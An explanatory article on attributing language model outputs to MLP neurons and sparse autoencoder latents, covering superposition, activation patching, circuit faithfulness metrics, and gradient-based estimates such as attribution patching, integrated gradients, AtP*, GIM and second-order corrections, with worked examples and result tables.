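# Attributing Language Model Outputs to Neurons and to Sparse Autoencoder Latents

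## What are neurons, sparse autoencoder latents and circuits?

An attribution method scores how much each internal unit of a language model contributed to one of the model's outputs, such as its choice of "are" over "is" after the words "The parents". Attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Researchers use the scores to find a circuit, a small set of units that reproduces the behaviour. They can then inspect, switch off or edit those units.

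Researchers disagree about what to count as a unit. A neuron is a number that the model itself computes, whereas a latent is a number computed by a second network, which researchers train to break the model's activations into simpler parts. Most fine-grained circuit work has used latents because researchers believed that neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can work just as well if one looks at the right place in the network and uses the right scoring method.

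### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. At layer i, for one token,

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into the logits, one number for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large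 ones.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens so far, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose between "does" and "do". It makes this choice at "like", and only attention can bring the information that "athlete" is singular to that position.

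The MLP works on each position separately. In the original transformer it multiplied its input by a matrix, applied a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate, and multiplied by a second matrix. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated version:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

Here x is the residual stream after attention, rescaled to a standard size, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function of z, so it is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Each coordinate of h is a neuron. Neuron j has two sets of input weights (row j of W_gate and row j of W_up) and one set of output weights (column j of W_down).

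Suppose the gate side of a neuron comes to 2.0 and the up side to −1.5. SiLU(2.0) is about 1.76, and multiplying it by −1.5 gives an activation of about −2.64. Older neurons with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, could not have negative activations. A gated neuron can take large values of either sign, often with a different meaning for each, so Arora and colleagues describe the positive and negative sides separately.

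### Why the choice of vector matters

The equation for m is worth writing out as a sum over neurons:

m = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + h_3 d_3 + …

where d_j is column j of W_down. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream, multiplied by its activation. The vector h thus keeps the neurons apart, while m mixes them: the seventh coordinate of m is a weighted sum over every neuron in the layer. The two vectors also differ in size, since an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

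Both vectors have been called neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any direction along a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, and builds its neuron circuits from MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues object that this choice leaves out h, where individual axes are most likely to be meaningful.

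Their reason is that the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs. If we multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by any rotation R, and apply the reverse rotation in every matrix that takes its input from the stream, the two rotations cancel wherever a layer uses the stream, even though the stream's coordinates now hold different numbers. Elhage and colleagues fold the normalisation steps into the neighbouring matrices to make this work. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes one set of axes in the stream better than another. The MLP output is one of the terms in the stream's sum, so its axes are just as arbitrary.

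The trick fails on h because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the two-dimensional vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes. Researchers say that h has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages the model to line up its features with the axes. This makes it plausible that single neurons stand for something, but doesn't establish that they do.

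The contrast between h and the residual stream is less sharp in trained models than the rotation argument implies. Earlier work found evidence that the stream's coordinates stand out from random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each dimension separately, and confidently rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes.

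### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron can be hard to interpret even when its axis is meaningful. A polysemantic neuron, for example, is strongly active for two or more unrelated concepts. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that intervening on the neuron changes the model's behaviour for both concepts.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Elhage and colleagues noticed early on that models are under pressure to do this. The first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons share the stream.

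Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, with two features and a single number to hold them. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores

s = f_1 − f_2

ReLU(s) recovers f_1 and ReLU(−s) recovers f_2, unless both features are present at once. With probability p², both are present, so they cancel and the input looks as if it had neither. For p = 0.01 that is one input in 10,000, and the recovered values account for about 99% of the variance of each feature (exactly 1 − p/(1−p)). The best linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance, however rare the features are. Packing features together therefore loses little information when they are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

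The drawback is that the single unit s now responds to two unrelated things. If a language model stores its features this way throughout, with feature directions at all angles to the axes, most neurons will respond to mixtures of features, and a researcher would do better to look for the feature directions by learning latents.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie on perpendicular directions, at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and a rotation separates the features perfectly. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as an open hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also note that methods for learning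 latents can find interpretable directions where no superposition exists, so the success of such a method does not prove superposition either.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how much of each direction to use, and a decoder adds the directions up:

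z = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + b_dec

Each z_i is a latent, and v_i is its direction, usually of length one. The dictionary has many more latents than x has coordinates. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many in their SAEs for the small open model Pythia-70M. The part of x that the sum misses, x − x̂, accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance, and they kept it in their circuits as an extra unit called the error node.

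The standard way to train an SAE is to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. The penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero on each token. If the v_i had no fixed length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every z_i and lengthening the v_i to match, without making the latents any sparser.

SAEs differ mainly in g, the rule that selects which latents stay above zero. Suppose the encoder gives four latents the scores 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7.

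| Rule | What it keeps | Result on the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive score | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | the k largest positive scores | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 1.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.5 | each score above that latent's own learned threshold | 3.0, 0, 0.4, 0 |

A ReLU SAE needs the penalty to become sparse, but the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be large. TopK avoids this by fixing the number of active latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 latents at each token position. Among widely used public collections, Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B) uses TopK and Gemma Scope (for the Gemma 2 models) uses JumpReLU.

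A transcoder has almost the same equations and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

z = g(W_in x_in + b_in)

x_out ≈ W_out z + b_out

An SAE on the MLP output describes the vector the MLP has computed, but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input. It is in effect another MLP with more hidden units, only a few of which are active at a time. These hidden units are its latents, and each has input and output weights, like a neuron. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer, and the prediction for a layer is the sum of the contributions from latents in that layer and all earlier ones.

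### Activation patching

To find out whether a unit matters for an output, one can change the unit and see what happens. Activation patching does this with a pair of inputs. Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input. The procedure is to run the model on the patch input and store the value of one unit, then run it on the clean input with the unit forced to the stored value, letting everything downstream recompute. The effect of the unit is

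m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where a is the unit's activation, "do" marks the forced value, and m is a metric, a single number that summarises the output. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so signs can flip between papers.

The most common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If the difference is −3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the patched run, swapping in the unit's plural value has an effect of +2.0, towards the plural verb. The difference does not change when something raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a verb comes next, so it isolates the choice between singular and plural. Marks and colleagues use the difference in log probability, which is the same quantity because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total.

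When there is no natural second input, researchers replace the activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Zero is simpler, but if the unit is rarely zero, the patched model is in a state that normal text would not produce.

Patching gives direct causal evidence, so it is the reference for judging scores that take less compute. However, it requires a separate run of the model for every unit at every token position, which is impractical when a model has tens of thousands of latents per layer.

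### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a circuit can have more nodes than distinct neurons. The simplest way to build a circuit is to score every node and keep the k highest-scoring ones.

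Mean ablation tests a circuit by setting every node outside it to that node's average over a dataset and computing the nodes inside as usual. If the dataset contains both singular and plural subjects, the averages still show that a subject occurred, but only the circuit can supply whether it was singular or plural.

Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, M∖C for everything outside it and ∅ for the empty circuit, where every node sits at its average. With m(·) as the metric averaged over the test sentences,

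faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 in favour of the correct verb. With everything ablated it drops to 0.5, with the circuit alone it is 3.3, and with the circuit removed and everything else intact it is 0.8. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

completeness = (0.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.3 / 3.5 ≈ 0.09

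The circuit alone keeps 80% of the behaviour (its faithfulness), and the rest of the model keeps 9% without it (its completeness). The ideal values are 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is good. Both numbers can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the circuit leaves out units that work against the correct verb, it can score 4.4 by itself, which gives a faithfulness of 1.11.

Both numbers are necessary because a model can have redundant pathways. Suppose either of two parallel pathways is enough to choose the verb, and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit alone might score 3.8, and the model without it 3.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.94, which looks excellent, but its completeness of 0.89 suggests that it misses most of what the model could rely on.

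Some papers compute these quantities differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a sufficiency score that divides the circuit's metric by the full model's without subtracting a baseline. In the worked example, that gives 3.3 / 4.0, or about 0.83, but the empty circuit would still score 0.13. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures faithfulness by task accuracy and by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), Wang and colleagues (2022) tested completeness by knocking out random parts of a circuit and checking whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

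The word "completeness" has other uses too. Barez and colleagues use it for the share of the behaviour that the chosen components explain, so higher is better. Arora and colleagues also use it to mean that attribution scores add up to the quantity being explained. "Conservation" is a less confusing name for this property.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and fidelity

"Faithful" also has several meanings. For an attribution score, it means that the score agrees with activation patching, which is more plainly called accuracy. One can measure accuracy by correlating scores with patching effects or by averaging the absolute differences between them. For example, if patching gives three neurons effects of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and a method that uses less compute scores them 1.8, 0.6 and −0.9, the average absolute difference is about 0.13, so the method is accurate.

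A circuit's faithfulness is the ratio from the previous section. A method can score every unit accurately and still yield an unfaithful circuit. For example, if 10,000 neurons each contribute a small part of the logit difference, the top 100 will recover little of it, even if their scores are exact.

The word also describes models in which a learned substitute has replaced some of the original parts, though "fidelity" is the better term here. To test fidelity, researchers replace the activations with SAE reconstructions, or the MLPs with transcoders, and compare the new model's predictions with the original's. One common measure is the share of the performance lost under ablation that the substitute recovers. If the original model's prediction loss is 3.0, and it rises to 7.0 with the activations ablated and to 3.4 with the reconstructions, the substitute recovers 90%.

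Fidelity can be low even for carefully trained substitutes. Barez and colleagues discuss a case in which a cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model, and the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. The same kind of substitute can match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only if researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and add the missing error back at every layer. A circuit of latents can likewise have a high faithfulness score because it includes error nodes, although the latents alone would reproduce the model poorly. Neuron circuits avoid the fidelity problem because their neurons are already part of the model.

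## How do gradients estimate a neuron's effect, and when are they wrong?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit, but gradients can estimate the effects of patching without those runs. The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this rate for every activation in the model. Multiplying the rate by the change patching would make to the activation estimates the patching effect. The estimate is good if the rate stays roughly constant over that change, but it can be far off otherwise.

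### From inputs to hidden neurons

Researchers first used gradients to attribute outputs to inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Integrated gradients (IG) moves the input in a straight line from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to its actual value, and averages the gradients along the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons. As the input moves, a neuron's activation y moves too, and the neuron's conductance is

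conductance = sum over small steps of (gradient of the output with respect to y) × (change in y during the step)

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals integrated gradients (IG) along the path the hidden layer's activations follow, so standard gradient code can compute it.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied IG to the MLP neurons of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They wanted to find neurons that store facts, such as the capital of Ireland. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, averaged the gradient of the correct answer's probability over those steps, and multiplied the average by the activation. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact,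 choosing a cut-off that left two to five per fact on average. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they instead chose neurons by the size of the activation, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed gradients as a direct approximation to activation patching. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one activation, with everything downstream recomputed, and let δ be the difference between the activation's patched and clean values. A Taylor expansion gives

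M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a) δ + ½ M″(a) δ² + …

The left side is the patching effect. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right:

estimate = M′(a) δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on "The teacher" and 2.5 on "The teachers", and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 0.4 in the clean run. The estimated effect of patching in the plural value is then 0.4 × 2.0 = +0.8. Nanda patched clean values into the run on the altered prompt and took the gradient there, but the formula is the same. For a vector unit, such as an attention head's output, the estimate is the sum of these products over its coordinates.

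One forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences δ, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes, however many units there are. Nanda calculated that this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The saving is larger for neurons because there are many more of them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt.

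The same idea works for edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) estimated the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, then pruned the least important edges to get a circuit.

### How the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching can miss an effect or overestimate its size. Suppose the metric is M(a) = ReLU(a − 2) and patching moves a from 1 to 4. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the function is flat at a = 1, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives 0 × 3 = 0, which is a false negative. If patching instead moves a from 4 to 1, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −3, although the true effect is −2.

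IG gives the right answer because it averages the gradient over the whole path from 1 to 4. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the change of 3 gives 2.

If M(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes up the difference. The second-order term doesn't improve the estimate in the ReLU example, however, because the second derivative at a = 1 is also zero. A correction computed only from the starting point can't account for a bend further along the path.

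The ReLU example also shows why it matters where we measure a neuron. If we measure it after the ReLU, the same intervention moves its value from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 throughout, and the linear estimate is exactly 2. Kramár and colleagues chose activations after the nonlinearity for this reason.

The size of the change also affects how accurate the estimate is. On GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated patching well for attention head outputs and most layer outputs, but badly for the whole residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. A likely reason is that layer normalisation rescales the stream before each block, and a change that is large relative to the stream also changes the scaling.

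### Integrated gradients for internal units

Several methods are called integrated gradients (IG), and they differ in what they vary along the path. If only one unit varies, the average gradient times the distance equals the patching effect, given enough steps, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Dai and colleagues' score therefore approximates the effect of restoring a neuron from zero. But varying one unit at a time loses the speed advantage, because each unit needs its own set of runs.

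Other versions change many units' activations at once. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the two input prompts. It averages the gradients over the blended inputs and multiplies the average by the unit's total change in activation. This takes only a few times as long as attribution patching. Marks and colleagues instead blended the activations one layer at a time, so they needed a separate set of runs for each layer.

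| Version | What moves | What the scores measure | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | the input, and all units with it | each unit's share of the output change along the path | one set for the whole model |
| EAP-IG | the input, and all units with it | a similar share, but without exact conservation | one set for the whole model |
| IG over activations | all units in one layer | each unit's share of the effect of patching the layer | one set per layer |
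| Single-unit IG | one unit | the effect of patching that unit alone | one set per unit |

EAP-IG and conductance use the same path but can give different scores. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1, a hidden unit computes y = x², and the output is y². The output changes by 1. The conductance of y is also 1, because conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in y at that step and adds the results. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2/3, by the total change in y, which is 1, and so gives 2/3. Conductance accounts for the full change in output here because all of it passes through y. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every MLP layer, so the conductances of one layer's neurons add up only to the part of the change that passes through them.

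When units are redundant, IG can give very different scores depending on whether it moves one unit or many. Let M = min(a + b, 1), and suppose patching takes both a and b from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone has no effect, because the other keeps the metric at 1, so single-unit IG scores both at 0. If both move together, the metric stays at 1 for the first half of the path and then falls to 0, and joint IG gives each unit −0.5. Both scores are valid, since single-unit IG measures the effect of patching one unit alone and joint IG gives each unit a fair share of the effect of patching both. But if the reference is activation patching one unit at a time, joint IG is inaccurate here even with infinitely many steps.

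Dhamdhere and colleagues found this difference in an image network. They removed filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across an image) one at a time and compared the drop in the top label's score with several attribution scores. The drop correlated more strongly with the gradient times the activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). They argued that removing filters one at a time is artificially similar to taking a gradient. Conductance did better when they used the scores to select filters for training new classifiers.

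### AtP*: saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues studied when attribution patching misses important units in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated false negatives as the main problem, because one can remove false positives by patching the top-scoring units and discarding those with little effect. They found two common causes of false negatives and proposed a fix for each, calling the combined method AtP*.

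Saturation is the ReLU problem inside attention. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. When one token has nearly all the weight, the softmax is almost flat. At a weight of 0.999, for example, the slope of the weight with respect to its own score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Patching the key might lower the weight to 0.1, but the gradient gives almost no sign of this. The repair is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards:

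estimate = (patched weights − clean weights) · (gradient with respect to the weights)

Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. It does not change the estimates for neurons measured after their nonlinearity, which do not feed directly into a softmax.

Cancellation can affect neurons too. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.05. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.00, an error of only about 5%, the neuron's estimated total effect is 0. GradDrop reduces this problem by computing the scores repeatedly, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 36-layer model like Pythia-12B, blocking the later layer gives a score of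 1.00 and blocking any other layer gives 0, so the final score is 1/35, or about 0.03. This is still too low, but it distinguishes the neuron from one with no effect.

GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer. It recovered the worst false negatives among Pythia-12B neurons on a prompt pair about cities and countries. For two of the three neurons that Kramár and colleagues highlighted, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why the gradient missed it. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts. They recommend plain attribution patching for estimating neurons' effects over a distribution of prompts.

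The paper's evaluation measured how quickly each method finds the most important units, but did not test how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. To check for units that a method has missed, the paper proposes patching random subsets of the low-scoring units and using the results to put a statistical bound on the largest remaining effect.

### GIM: estimating joint effects

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) instead tried to estimate what happens when several interacting units change together. In the example min(a + b, 1), this means giving credit to both a and b. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes three rules of the backward pass.

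The first change deals with redundancy in attention. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and a third token almost none, and the first two carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of one just moves weight to the other, so the output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. If s_k is the weight on token k and g_k is the gradient with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the score of token j is

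s_j × sum over k of s_k (g_j − g_k)

When the attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and their gradients are 1, 1 and 0, the first token's score gradient is zero. GIM evens out the weights by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. If they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the first token's score gradient becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, so the token gets some credit. Edin and colleagues chose this rule because it approximated joint ablation well in experiments.

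GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise, removing one component shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation scales up the others and the removed component looks less important than it is.

The last change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, as in a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues give the example of Q = 4X and K = 5X with X = 3, so that QK = 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, because it counts the contribution of X once through Q and once through K. Halving the estimate gives the right answer, but only because the baseline is zero. If patching moves X from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary gradient estimates a fall of 120 and the halved gradient a fall of 60. Halving can therefore make the estimate worse when the two prompts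 are similar, as they usually are in circuit work.

Edin and colleagues reported that their method, GIM, had the best results on the circuit localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures the faithfulness of whole circuits. But GIM's scores for the most important attention heads are often less accurate than those of plain attribution patching.

### The second-order correction

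The evidence for this comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, who measured the errors of attribution patching and used the next term of the Taylor expansion to correct them. For a unit that is a vector, the second derivative becomes the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives for every pair of coordinates. The error splits into two parts:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

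We can compute the quadratic part without writing out H. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product, and the dot product of Hδ and δ then gives δᵀHδ. For one unit, the correction takes one more backward pass than attribution patching.

The remainder grows with the cube of δ if H changes smoothly. When δ is large, splitting the patch into K smaller steps, with a fresh gradient and correction at each, can reduce the error. For example, if M(a) = a³ and a moves from 1 to 2, the true effect is 7. Attribution patching gives 3 and the correction adds 3, which leaves an error of 1. With two half-steps, the corrected estimate is 6.75 and the error is 0.25. In general, the error bound is proportional to 1/K².

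To decide which units need correcting, Zhang and Wang compare the size of the correction with the size of the original estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the a² example, the score is 4/4 = 1, which suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. By correcting only the units flagged at a threshold of 0.1, Zhang and Wang kept 97% of the improvement on one GPT-2 task with 28% of the compute.

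Attention head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small detects repeated names. Activation patching ranks it seventh in importance among the model's 144 heads on a name task, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to be excluded from most circuits. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

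### Results from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested five model families. Their main comparison covers attention heads on three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In greater-than, it must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. In factual completion, it finishes a statement of fact. The numbers below are average errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. IG here changes one head at a time.

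| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M), indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 (124M), greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
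| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

The five-step correction is about as accurate as IG with the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang did not run IG on the largest models because they estimated that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Their correction is faster partly because it computes one Hessian-vector product for all units together and then divides the result among them. This shortcut adds interactions between units to the estimates for individual units. If M = ab and both a and b move from 1 to 2, patching a alone increases M by 1. Attribution patching estimates this correctly, but the shared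 product would add ½ to the estimate.

On Pythia-410M's name task, a single correction more than doubles the error, because the patch is too large for one quadratic step. On factual completion, no method's error gets far below 40% on the Gemma and Llama models, even though single-head IG should converge on the exact effect. More steps do not seem to help, since IG's error on the Pythia name task was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Something other than curvature along the path probably contributes to these errors.

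GIM was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. But over all heads of Pythia-410M, not just the top five, GIM's typical error was 2.6%, against 4.4% for attribution patching. Both results can hold if GIM mainly distorts the estimates for the heads that matter most.

### Which units need correcting

The results for other kinds of units matter more for neuron circuits. These are median relative errors over many units and prompts:

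| Unit | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron's input, before the nonlinearity | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron's input, before the nonlinearity | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neuron | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
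| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

Attribution patching is accurate for neurons after the nonlinearity. The correction barely improves these estimates, and Zhang and Wang recommend not using it for them. But both Pythia models have ungated MLPs, so the table doesn't show how accurate the method is for the gated neurons in Llama or Qwen.

The table also sits awkwardly with the paper's main claim, which is that most of the error comes from nonlinearities downstream of the patched unit. Let z be a neuron's input, f the nonlinearity, a = f(z) the activation, and G(a) the metric as computed by the rest of the network. By the chain rule, the curvature with respect to z is

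G″(a) f′(z)² + G′(a) f″(z)

The first term comes from the downstream network and the second from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found that the total was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) across three model families, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with ½ f″(z) δ² gave errors above 750%. They concluded that local corrections can't work.

However, this local correction leaves out G′(a), the slope of the rest of the network. If everything downstream were linear with a slope of 0.1, all the curvature would come from the neuron, but ½ f″(z) δ² would still be ten times too large. A poor match with f″(z) alone is therefore weak evidence about where the curvature comes from. Measuring the neuron after its nonlinearity is a better test, because it removes the neuron's own curvature without changing the downstream network. On Pythia-410M, this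 cuts the error from 35% to 4%, which suggests that most of the error for neurons comes from their own nonlinearity. For attention heads and whole-layer outputs, downstream curvature remains a plausible explanation.

Zhang and Wang tested SAE latents in only one small experiment. They used residual-stream SAEs at two layers of GPT-2 Small and 50 prompts from the name task. About 2,500 latents per layer had a measurable effect, and they tested those. Attribution patching already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with activation patching, and the correction reduced the small remaining error by 82 to 86%. They did not test transcoders or SAEs on MLP outputs. Patching latents directly at one layer also doesn't show what happens when an upstream change alters which latents an SAE selects.

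### Mixing estimates with exact measurements

Another way to improve the estimates is to patch some neurons exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many neurons have the same sign on a given prompt. They therefore patch a small sample of neurons and add the median error to the estimates for all the neurons they haven't measured. They use their remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the highest scores.

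With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26%, compared with spending the same time measuring only the top-scoring neurons. The reduction was 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer. The sample has to include ordinary neurons, because shifting the estimates by the median error of the top-scoring neurons instead made them worse in eight of nine settings.

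The number of neurons a circuit study must measure depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues aimed to bring the total error in Gemma-2-9B below 1% of the total effect by measuring only the top-scoring neurons. They had to measure 32 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect object identification, and 5,664 (about 40%) for factual completion.

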